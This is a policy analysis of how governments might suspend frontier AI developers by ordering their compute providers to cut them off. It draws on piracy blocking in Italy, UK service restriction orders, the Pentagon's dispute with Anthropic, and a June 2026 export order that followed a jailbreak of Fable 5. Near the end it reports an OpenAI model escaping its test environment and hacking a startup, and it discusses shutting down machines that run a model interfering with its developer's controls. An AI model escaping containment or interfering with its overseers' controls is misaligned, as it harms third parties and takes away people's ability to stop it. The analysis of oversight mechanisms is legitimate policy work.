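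In January 2026, almost eleven months after the order, AGCOM fined Cloudflare €14.2 million, or 1% of its global revenue. The law allows up to 2%. AGCOM commissioner Elisa Giomi voted against the fine. Cloudflare has appealed and, according to the blog post *Cloudflare Defies Italy's Piracy Shield*, threatened to remove its servers from Italian cities.

Cloudflare has some support for its complaints about procedure. Its *Standing up for the open Internet* cites a June 2025 letter from the European Commission that criticized the lack of oversight, and reports that an Italian court told AGCOM in December 2025 to hand over the records behind its blocking orders. This account comes from a company facing a large fine in the dispute, but the wrongful blocks make the criticism easy to believe.

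The target of a provider order would be easier to find than the targets of Piracy Shield. Pirate streams move to new addresses within minutes, which is why Piracy Shield's deadline is so short. A developer using 38,000 accelerators cannot move them, and would probably need weeks or months to find that many for rent elsewhere. A regulator would therefore have more time to check that it has the right company, unless the danger is immediate.

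### Britain's orders against supporting services

The UK has a court procedure for much the same purpose. Under *Online Safety Act 2023, Section 144* (2023), the communications regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court for a "service restriction order" against anyone who provides an "ancillary service" to a website or app that is breaking the Act. The supplier need not be in the UK. The Act's examples include payment companies, search engines and advertising services, but the Act defines an ancillary service as one that directly or indirectly helps to provide the regulated service, which seems broad enough to cover a cloud host.

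Ofcom normally has to show that the site is breaking its duties and that the failure is continuing. The court must also find that the order is appropriate for preventing harm to people in the UK and proportionate to the risk. It must consider the rights of the site, the site's users and the supplier. An order can require the supplier to end an existing contract, so Parliament has already dealt with one problem that an American law on provider orders would face.

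The next three sections cover faster and stronger measures:

- *Online Safety Act 2023, Section 145* (2023) allows interim orders, for cases too dangerous to leave until Ofcom has established the violation.
- *Online Safety Act 2023, Section 146* (2023) allows orders that block access to the site, if a service restriction order has failed to prevent significant harm or would be unlikely to. These can bind internet providers and app stores.
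- *Online Safety Act 2023, Section 147* (2023) allows interim versions of those blocking orders.

Section 148 lets Ofcom keep pursuing the site itself at the same time.

Ofcom has been slow to use these powers. In January 2026, while it was investigating the social network X over images made with the chatbot Grok, its officials said that a court application would have to clear a high bar (Figueiredo, 2026, *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of 'high bar'*). On May 13 Ofcom announced that it was preparing an application against a suicide forum that it had begun investigating 13 months earlier and had already fined £950,000. The forum's deadline for complying then passed without a public update, according to Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up*.

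These powers could conceivably apply to an AI chatbot, since the Act covers search services and services where users share content. An order could require a payment company to stop processing subscriptions, or perhaps a cloud company to stop hosting the British version. Such an order would not stop a training run, because the Act regulates online services and the harm they do to people in the UK. If a developer were suspended for losing control of an internal model, there would be no British website to restrict.

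### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Anthropic case is the only one that involved a frontier developer. It began as a contract dispute when the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide the models without those limits. The threat to use the act was meant to keep the developer working rather than cut it off.

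On February 27, Hegseth posted on X that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Taken literally, this required Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell cloud services to the military, to stop supplying Anthropic with computing power.

The formal designation that followed was much narrower. It relied on two procurement laws and barred Anthropic's products from the department's systems and from contractors' work for it. A memo required the department to remove Claude within 180 days. The government had never before applied such a designation to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

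The cloud companies read the designation narrowly. Microsoft said its lawyers had concluded that Claude could stay available to customers outside the department, KQ2 reported. Google and Amazon released similar statements. In The Hans India's *Amazon Backs Anthropic AI Despite US Defense Ban*, an Amazon spokesperson added that the company was helping customers move their defense work to other models. These statements are about selling Claude, not renting machines to Anthropic, but a cloud company can hardly offer Claude to the public without running it somewhere. None of the three is publicly known to have reduced Anthropic's computing power.

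On March 26, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked one of the designations and the post, which had stood for 27 days. The government conceded that no statute supported the post. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 27, 2026), Lin called the post a "secondary boycott" and held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the department could still have enforced the post by quietly denying future contracts to companies that ignored it.

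Even an order without legal authority did some damage. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of dealing with it. Several law firms suggested that defense contractors reconsider their relationship with the company. One Anthropic partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not part of the Defense Department. By contrast, the defense contractor Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

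Anthropic did worse in its other lawsuit, over the designation under the second procurement law. On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a conflict. On September 25 the court ruled for the government, 2 to 1. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude so that it wouldn't do certain national security work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

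On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). For now, contractors may not use Claude in Pentagon work but can use it elsewhere. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling leaves contractors unsure what else might count as a supply-chain risk.

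The designation limited who could buy from Anthropic but did not restrict its suppliers, as a provider order would. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, but a developer that loses defense customers can keep training models. Only Hegseth's post would have affected Anthropic's access to computing power, and the government did not defend the post in court.

### Why some suppliers obey early and others resist

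Suppliers in these cases did not comply more readily when the law was clearer. Microsoft dropped Nayara although it may have had no obligation to, then kept working with Anthropic despite a cabinet secretary's public order. Cloudflare resisted a formal order for almost a year, while Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores for weeks after a president had reassured them.

Money explains much of how these suppliers responded. Nayara was a minor customer, and a sanctions violation could have been expensive for Microsoft. Anthropic had agreed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which also planned to invest in Anthropic. Cloudflare's fine was 1% of its revenue. For an app store carrying TikTok, even a 1% chance of the maximum penalty would have meant an expected cost of $8.5 billion, far more than the store could earn from one free app in a month. Legal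 advice must have mattered too. The Pentagon also narrowed its demand to Microsoft within a week.

A frontier developer is a very large customer, so a regulator should expect its providers to read a vague order narrowly. But a provider might drop a small AI startup over a rumor or an official's post, because keeping such a small customer is not worth the trouble.

The Constitution limits informal pressure, at least when the government is punishing speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a New York regulator could not coerce insurers into dropping the gun-rights group because of its views. Lin relied on that case in ruling for Anthropic. A developer that had recently criticized the government could make the same argument if its provider dropped it after an official's phone call. The argument would be harder to make against a suspension based on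 a failed safety test.

### What happens when the government changes its mind

Congress passed the TikTok law with large majorities and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously, yet the ban affected most users for less than a day. The law relied on suppliers' fear of the Justice Department, which the president controlled. A suspended AI developer would have good reason to ask the president for a similar reprieve, and might have a stronger claim to the president's attention if the military used its models.

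Suppliers still worry about penalties after an official promises not to enforce a law. The government generally has five years to sue for civil penalties, so a later administration could in theory have pursued Apple for what it did in 2025. That is presumably why the app stores wanted letters, and why the government used them to give up its claims instead of merely postponing them. It is doubtful that an attorney general can permanently waive a statute this way, but nobody has tested it against these companies.

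The Pentagon's resolve was hard to judge. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, his negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April, several agencies were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. After Lin's August ruling, Michael insisted that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. A cloud company deciding whether to give up a customer worth billions therefore had good reason to wait a few weeks.

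An order telling a provider to close the developer's accounts is somewhat less exposed to a loss of support, because it takes effect at once and somebody has to act to reverse it. But a suspension that lasts for months still needs continued support, because the provider is losing revenue, the developer is lobbying, and the developer's customers want their service back.

### Mistakes under a deadline

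Italy's Piracy Shield is an example of speed replacing checking. From February 2024 to January 2026 it added an average of more than 110 addresses a day. If an official had spent 15 minutes on each, the work would have taken about 20,000 hours, or roughly six full-time staff over the period. Italy could have afforded that, but checking is difficult because reports cluster during matches and a block is worthless once the match has ended.

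Orders against frontier developers would be rare, so a regulator could have several people check each one. In Italy, unrelated websites suffered because they shared an address with a target. With compute, the errors would come instead from reseller accounts that serve many customers. Corporate ties can cause similar harm. When TikTok went offline, so did *Marvel Snap*, a card game made by an American studio, because a ByteDance subsidiary published it. The studio said it had not expected this.

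How easily a mistake can be undone also matters. An internet provider can restore a wrongly blocked website in minutes. But if a cloud company closes the wrong startup's account and rents the accelerators it was using to someone else, the startup may wait months for replacements.

Britain's procedure would catch most such errors, since a judge has to consider the supplier and the users before anything happens. But it is slow, and Ofcom took 13 months to begin preparing an application against one forum. For AI, the interim orders are the more useful model, because they let a court act on a likely violation and settle the rest later. Ofcom is not publicly known to have obtained one, so nobody knows how long a judge would take to decide.

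## Whether an order to the provider is faster than an order to the developer

Ordering a developer to stop is probably faster if it is willing to obey. If it refuses, its providers can probably stop it sooner than a court can. Only the first claim has much evidence. In June 2026, Anthropic took two models offline within about five hours of receiving a letter from the Commerce Department. Nobody has measured how quickly an order to providers would stop a frontier developer, so estimates of that speed rest on reasoning and assumed figures.

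### Where the time goes

After the decision to suspend a developer, somebody has to identify the right company, deliver the order, check that it is valid, carry it out, and confirm that the work has stopped.

A regulator already knows where to send an order to the developer. Before an order to a provider can take effect, the regulator has to find out who supplies the computing power, and the provider has to find the developer's accounts. The largest compute contracts are usually public, but smaller rentals and reseller accounts are not. A license could require the developer to give the regulator a current list of its providers, which would remove much of this delay if the developer reported them honestly.

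Delivering an order is quick if the contacts are registered in advance. But an order to the provider may need several deliveries, and a provider abroad may not accept one from a foreign regulator.

Whichever company receives the order, its lawyers will ask whether it is genuine and lawful. A developer has more to dispute, because it knows its model and may think the regulator has the facts wrong. A provider knows little about the model but will worry about breaking its contract with the developer, unless the law gives it immunity.

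Carrying out the order is easy for both, though a developer can disable a single model more neatly than a provider can.

An order to the provider makes it easier to confirm that the developer has stopped, because the provider can check its own machines. Anyone can check that a public chatbot no longer answers, but without the provider's help, a regulator would have to trust the developer or send inspectors to find out whether training or internal use has stopped.

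### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos went to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. Amazon researchers soon found a jailbreak, a way to prompt Fable past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem to White House officials on a June 11 call about another subject. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he and Bessent spoke the same day.

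eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House called Anthropic at about 1 pm Eastern time on June 12 and demanded that it disable the models within about 90 minutes. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and withdrawing the models. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other available models could do the same things. The models were still online when the deadline passed.

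A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm. It required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreign person access, wherever that person was. The requirement would last "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

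| When (Eastern time) | What happened | Time since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| June 12, about 1:00 pm | The White House demands that Anthropic act within about 90 minutes | – |
| June 12, 5:21 pm | The letter arrives | 0 |
| June 12, 8:50 pm | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended both models | 3 hours 29 minutes |
| June 12, 9:26 pm | Amazon Web Services posts a notice that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | 4 hours 5 minutes |
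| June 12, by 10:00 pm | Both models are offline | Under 4 hours 40 minutes |
| June 26 | Commerce exempts a list of Mythos 5 users | 14 days |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the controls | 18 days |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | 19 days |

The 8:50 pm entry is slightly uncertain because its source, a copy of Anthropic's notice in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), gives the time as 12:50 am on June 13 without a time zone. That time fits the other reports only if it is in Coordinated Universal Time, four hours ahead of Eastern.

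The government took more than four hours to put its demand in writing, and Anthropic then took about as long to switch the models off. An official who wants a faster stop could therefore save as much time by preparing the written order in advance as by sending it to the provider instead of the developer.

The letter restricted access to finished models and did not order Anthropic to stop training. American employees could presumably have kept using both models internally. The four to five hours therefore measure how fast a willing developer can withdraw a public service. Stopping a large training run might take more or less time.

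### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The letter allowed Anthropic to serve American citizens and lawful residents inside the United States. To serve only them, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's location and nationality. An internet address gives a rough location but not citizenship, so Anthropic could not have distinguished a Canadian engineer in Seattle from an American at the next desk. The Canadian's use of the model would be a "deemed export".

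Business customers made the problem harder. When a company builds Fable into its own product, Anthropic sees the company's account and the requests but may know nothing about the people who typed them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic could not have asked users for identity documents and required businesses to vouch for their staff in one evening, but with a few weeks' notice it might have done so and kept some American users online. An order to the provider would not have solved this problem, since a company that rents machines to Anthropic knows even less about who is using the chatbot.

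### What the cloud companies did

No cloud company is publicly known to have received its own order. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke all users' access to both models, to support compliance with the directive. The revocation applied in all regions, according to AWS's status notice, copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026).

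Other companies that offered Fable also withdrew it after hearing from Anthropic, or lost access when Anthropic suspended it. GitHub (2026) suspended the model in its Copilot programming tools after Anthropic's announcement. Netlify, which forwards its customers' requests to AI models, reported the next morning that requests to Fable were failing because Anthropic had suspended it (copy in Pingoru's *Netlify incident*, 2026). Anthropic said on June 30 that it would re-enable access on Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, which also sold Fable. This suggests that Anthropic had arranged the withdrawal there as well.

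Amazon posted its notice 36 minutes after Anthropic posted its own. This is the closest thing to a measurement of how fast a provider can withdraw a frontier model, but it is imprecise because Amazon may have revoked access before posting the notice or finished some time later. The conditions were also easy. Amazon was acting at its customer's request, so it did not have to look for hidden accounts or worry about breaking a contract, and it had known about the jailbreak for longer than the government had.

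### Two legal grounds and no known review

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Commerce does not have to publish a rule first, so the tool is fast. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

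- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds are open to challenge. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person. Export rules also exempt software that is already widely available, which might have included Fable. It was also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

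Under the statute, several agencies identify emerging technologies together, with a period for public comment. No such review of Fable or Mythos is publicly known. Officials outside Commerce were involved, since Bessent had been leading the administration's response to Mythos and the National Security Agency had reportedly pushed for emergency controls before Fable came out. But Jassy spoke to Bessent on a Thursday and Lutnick's letter went out the next day, which left little time for a formal process. Six days after that letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) released a letter to Commerce questioning what looked like a significant new use of export controls. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes law professor Alan Rozenshtein's criticism that the government had enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for when to use it.

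Anthropic complied with the order before disputing it. In a statement that evening, it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that a demonstration it had reviewed showed minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in a statute. Because Anthropic complied first, the validity check took almost no time, even though the order was arguably invalid. A regulator can't count on every developer to comply before disputing an order.

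### The harm and the lawsuit

Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but it had been available for only three days and Anthropic's other models stayed online, so few businesses are likely to have depended on it. Losing Mythos may have mattered more, because its partners were using it to find and repair flaws in their own software. The shutdown also unsettled foreign allies that relied on Mythos, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

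One customer, the American company Legion LegalTech, sued. It employs developers who work from Canada and lost access to Fable. In its complaint, the company claimed a contractual right to use the model, which it called integral to building and operating its platform (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026). It filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in Washington on June 23, asked the court to vacate the order, and signaled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026).

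Legion blamed the government rather than its supplier. The complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, says that Anthropic complied "under threat of enforcement consequences". A cloud company ordered to cut off a developer would want its own customers to take the same position.

No ruling in the case is publicly known. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which probably left the court little to decide. Courts sometimes review an order that has ended if a similar one is likely, but a short suspension can easily end before a judge rules on whether it was legal.

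### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by June 14, and by June 16 the talks had reached an impasse. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5 (quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The exemption covered listed organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter left the controls on Fable unchanged (Fortune, 2026). Mayer Brown dates it one week after the first letter, but the two are dated two weeks apart.

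Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. It also said that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is right, the order restricted access to very little dangerous capability.

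Late on June 30, Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Fable was back on Anthropic's own services the next day.

### A developer that stalls or refuses

Anthropic's responses to government demands in 2026 varied. Some weeks before Fable's launch, officials asked it to cut off a telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company did so quickly. On June 12 it spent the afternoon contesting an oral ultimatum, then obeyed a written order within hours. In February it had refused the Pentagon outright. A day before the deadline reported in OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to unrestricted military use.

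The February refusal is weak evidence that Anthropic would defy a suspension. Anthropic could afford to lose a defense contract, whereas Lutnick threatened criminal penalties in his letter. A developer might still defy a suspension if it thought the order was unlawful, or if obeying would ruin it.

The table below compares the routes in hours. Every figure is an assumption, though the total for the cooperative developer is close to the time Anthropic took in June. The slow developer spends three days asking for clarification and negotiating.

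| Stage | Cooperative developer | Slow developer | Developer that refuses | Provider order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Deliver the order | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Check its validity | 1.5 | 72 | Until a court enforces the order | 4 |
| Carry it out | 2 | 2 | 2, once forced | 2 |
| Confirm it | 1 | 1 | 1 or more | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 75.5 | Days to months | 11 |

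On these figures, an order to the provider takes six hours longer than an order to a developer that cooperates, but over two and a half days less than an order to one that stalls. If the regulator prepared a list of providers in advance and each provider could authenticate an order quickly, identifying the target and checking the order might take half an hour each. The provider route would then take five hours, the same as an order to a cooperative developer.

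A developer that refuses to comply could also slow its providers. It might rent machines through an unfamiliar subsidiary, or threaten to sue a provider that obeyed the order. These tactics could add hours or days to the time a provider takes to comply, but the developer can't simply keep its rented machines running while it disputes the order.

Court cases can take far longer than any of this. Anthropic won temporary relief within weeks of suing over the Pentagon's designation in March, but it waited until late August for the ruling described in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026). A judge can issue an emergency order within days, so a regulator would not normally have to wait five months to stop a defiant developer. But a developer under an order can keep operating in the meantime if it is willing to risk the penalties, whereas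 an order to the provider shuts off the developer's rented machines during the court case. This helps greatly if the regulator is right about the danger, but if the regulator is wrong, the developer suffers the whole loss before anyone has heard its side.

### When the developer has several providers

An order to several providers takes full effect only when the slowest one has acted. Suppose three providers need 2, 4 and 30 hours to cut off a developer. The average is 12 hours, but the developer can keep using the third provider's machines until hour 30. In that time, a training run already on those machines would continue, and the developer could move some of its public service there if it has spare capacity.

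Now assume that each of three providers has a 90% chance of acting within six hours, and that their chances are independent. The chance that all three act in time is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%.

If a developer uses three providers, and each independently has a 90% chance of cutting off service within six hours, there is a 73% chance that all three will have done so by then. With five providers, the chance falls to 59%. To reach 90% with three providers, each would need about a 96.5% chance of cutting off service in time.

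Independence is the most doubtful of these assumptions, because all three legal departments may hesitate over the same sentence if the order is ambiguous. As long as each provider's own chance of success is 90%, the chance of a complete stop must lie between 70%, if no two providers ever fail at the same time, and 90%, if all three always succeed or fail together. A clear order with a fixed deadline would help more than any change in how closely the providers' delays are linked, because it would raise all three individual chances.

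An order to the developer can still depend on more than one company. In June, Anthropic had to ask Amazon to withdraw models that Amazon was selling.

### Is a provider order mainly a backstop?

The June case strongly supports the view that a government should order the developer first and turn to providers only if the developer refuses. Anthropic complied the same evening, even though it thought the order was mistaken and had reasonable legal arguments against it. An order to close its cloud accounts would have shut down every Claude model running on those machines and would probably have taken longer.

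Amazon's position is another reason for caution. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, sold Fable to its own customers, and supplied the report that led to the order. A provider order to Amazon would have required it to act on its own complaint against a customer it partly owned.

The threat of a cut-off can work as a backstop even if it is never carried out, because a developer that expects to lose its computing power has less to gain from refusing to suspend a model. Suppose the model brings in $50 million a day and the developer expects to hold out for 30 days before a court forces it to stop, taking in $1.5 billion. At the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum of $20 million a day, the fines would come to $600 million, so refusing would still be profitable. If its providers cut it off after 11 hours, the developer would take in only about $23 million, roughly the fine for one day.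 It would also lose the use of its other models, which it could have kept running by obeying the order.

This reply seems right in principle, but the June case does not support it. Lutnick's letter threatened penalties and, as far as is publicly known, did not threaten Anthropic's supply of computing power. If criminal penalties are enough to make a large American company obey within hours, the threat of a cut-off can't speed up compliance by much. The threat should matter more for a developer that is close to bankruptcy, or one whose managers are abroad and beyond the reach of the country's courts.

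The threat also has to be believable. A developer whose models run in hospitals and banks may bet that the government will not risk cutting off all its models to enforce an order about one. The brief TikTok ban gives the developer some reason to think so.

Providers could also help if a developer wants to stop a model but can't. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its closed testing environment and hacked a startup. If a model interfered with its developer's controls, a provider could still turn off the machines it was running on, though not any copy running elsewhere. The developer would probably ask the provider to do this without waiting for an order, so an order would mainly help by giving the provider legal protection.

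A regulator can contact the providers before the developer has refused to comply. It could order the developer to stop within eight hours and tell the providers at the same time to authenticate the order, find the accounts and stand by. On the assumed figures, the providers would be ready just as the deadline expired, and a developer that refused would be offline three hours later, 11 hours after it received the order. If the regulator contacted the providers only after the deadline, the total would be 19 hours.

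Because this gives the developer eight hours' notice, the standby order would also need to block large outbound transfers from the start.

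## How much of a developer's compute an order to providers can stop

An order to providers can stop only the machines that those providers run. Its reach is the share of a developer's usable compute on machines whose operators the order binds:

Reach = compute run by operators the order binds ÷ all the compute the developer can use

Usable compute means machines that are running and available to the developer now, not capacity booked for later. The operator is the company that runs the machines, even if it doesn't own the chips or the building. Machines that a developer runs itself count toward its total compute but not toward the reach of an order to providers, because ordering Google, for example, to switch off its own computers is an order to the developer.

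At the end of 2025, an order binding every outside operator would have covered nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute. It would probably have covered a tenth or less of the compute at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX).

### Who rents, leases and owns

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much compute five American AI developers were using in December 2025. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI counts them in H100 equivalents, so a chip with twice an H100's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic counts as two. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, each range in brackets has a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

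| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (estimates, H100 equivalents) | Rented from other companies | Notable leases | Owned by the developer or its parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | Nearly all; in 2026 mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | 10-gigawatt campus (August 2026) | Very little |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | Nearly all; from Amazon and Google in 2025, with SpaceX, CoreWeave and others added in 2026 | First "Anthropic Direct" site opened in 2026 | Very little |
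| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | Google was due to rent about 280,000 from SpaceX from October 2026 | – | Nearly all (2025) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | About 9% (estimate, 2025), with more under contract for 2026 | Hyperion, a future site with joint owners | About 91% (estimate, 2025) |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million (0.59–0.79 million) | At most about 10% (estimate, 2025) | – | About 90% (estimate, 2025) |
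| Microsoft | No public estimate for its own models | Some, from smaller clouds | – | Most; nearly 3.5 million for all purposes, including customers (estimate, about the end of 2025) |
| Alibaba | No public estimate | Unknown | – | Runs its own cloud |

The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because SpaceX has published details about its main data centers. For OpenAI, Epoch AI started from the company's own figure of 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity. For Anthropic, it started from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how much of each company's compute goes to its AI lab. It is much more certain that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, and Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) confirms that both still rented most of their compute in 2026.

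Alibaba represents the leading Chinese developers, whose compute is harder to trace. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts Chinese companies' chips as one group. Epoch AI considers most of these chips likely to be in China, though the companies can also rent compute from clouds elsewhere.

A developer's suppliers can change quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center (about 280,000 H100 equivalents) and part of Colossus 2. The price was $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* (2026). If the rest of Anthropic's compute had stayed at the December level, Colossus 1 alone would have made up 19% of the new total. An order that bound Amazon and Google but left out SpaceX would have covered at most 81% of Anthropic's compute.

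### How large the gaps are

| What the order would miss | Size | Legal cause |
|---|---|---|
| Machines run by the developer or its parent | Roughly 90% or more at Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (estimates, end of 2025) | There is no separate provider to order |
| Leased chips at dedicated sites | Small in 2026, but growing | The site's operator may not count as a compute provider |
| Models that cloud companies host in their own name | About 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025; up to 25% on top of OpenAI's (estimates) | The order may cover only the developer's accounts |
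| Foreign-owned clouds | No public total | The operator may be outside the government's jurisdiction |
| American clouds' data centers abroad | No public total | Local law may require the service to continue |
| Copies of the weights held by others | No limit | The holder does not supply the developer |

Leasing is the gap in an order to providers that is most likely to grow. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing describes a plan, Anthropic Direct, meant to make the company less dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are all its suppliers, investors and competitors. Under the plan, partners find the land and power and manage the data centers, while Anthropic leases the compute. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years.

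Anthropic still buys very little outright. In the first half of 2026, it spent $482 million on property and equipment, while its signed leases that had not yet started came to about $321.4 billion. Both figures come from its IPO filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The filing also lists Fluidstack as a provider of data center operations.

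At such a site, one company may own the chips, another may own the building, and a third may employ the technicians. Anthropic presumably decides what runs on the chips. A law that covered only companies that rent out computing capacity might not apply to the technicians' employer, even though its staff could turn off the machines. Defining a provider as anyone who operates machines on a frontier developer's behalf would fix this.

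OpenAI has agreements of both kinds. In New Mexico, Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them, so Oracle could carry out an order in the usual way. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects about 5.1 million H100 equivalents there by late 2028, almost three times what OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025.

OpenAI also leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, August 2026). This appears to be the Ohio campus that OpenAI was negotiating for in June. Those talks were about a 20-year lease under which OpenAI would control the hardware, according to *OpenAI рассматривает аренду кампуса ЦОД в Огайо мощностью 10 ГВт* (ServerNews, 2026). *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* (Hsiao, 2026) calls this a pivot from building to renting in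 its headline. For the purposes of an order to providers, however, the lease would be closer to ownership, because SB Energy would be a landlord and not a cloud company.

Closing a developer's cloud accounts would not stop cloud companies from running its models in their own name. Suppose OpenAI rents 100 units of compute and Microsoft uses another 25 to sell OpenAI's models itself. Closing every OpenAI account would leave 25 of the 125 units, or 20%, still running those models. OpenAI could not use Microsoft's 25 units for training, so this gap matters if the regulator is worried about public use, but not if it only wants to stop the next training run.

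### What happens when an order removes 60%

An order to Amazon alone would have cut off part of Anthropic's compute. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the power available to Anthropic at the end of 2025 went to Trainium2 chips, which Amazon designs and rents out. Amazon also rented Anthropic some Nvidia chips.

Suppose an order removes 60% of a developer's compute. If training had been using all the machines, the remaining work would take at least

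1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as long.

A 40-day training run would take 100 days. It could take even longer, because the remaining chips may be of a different type or in separate data centers that cannot work together efficiently on one run.

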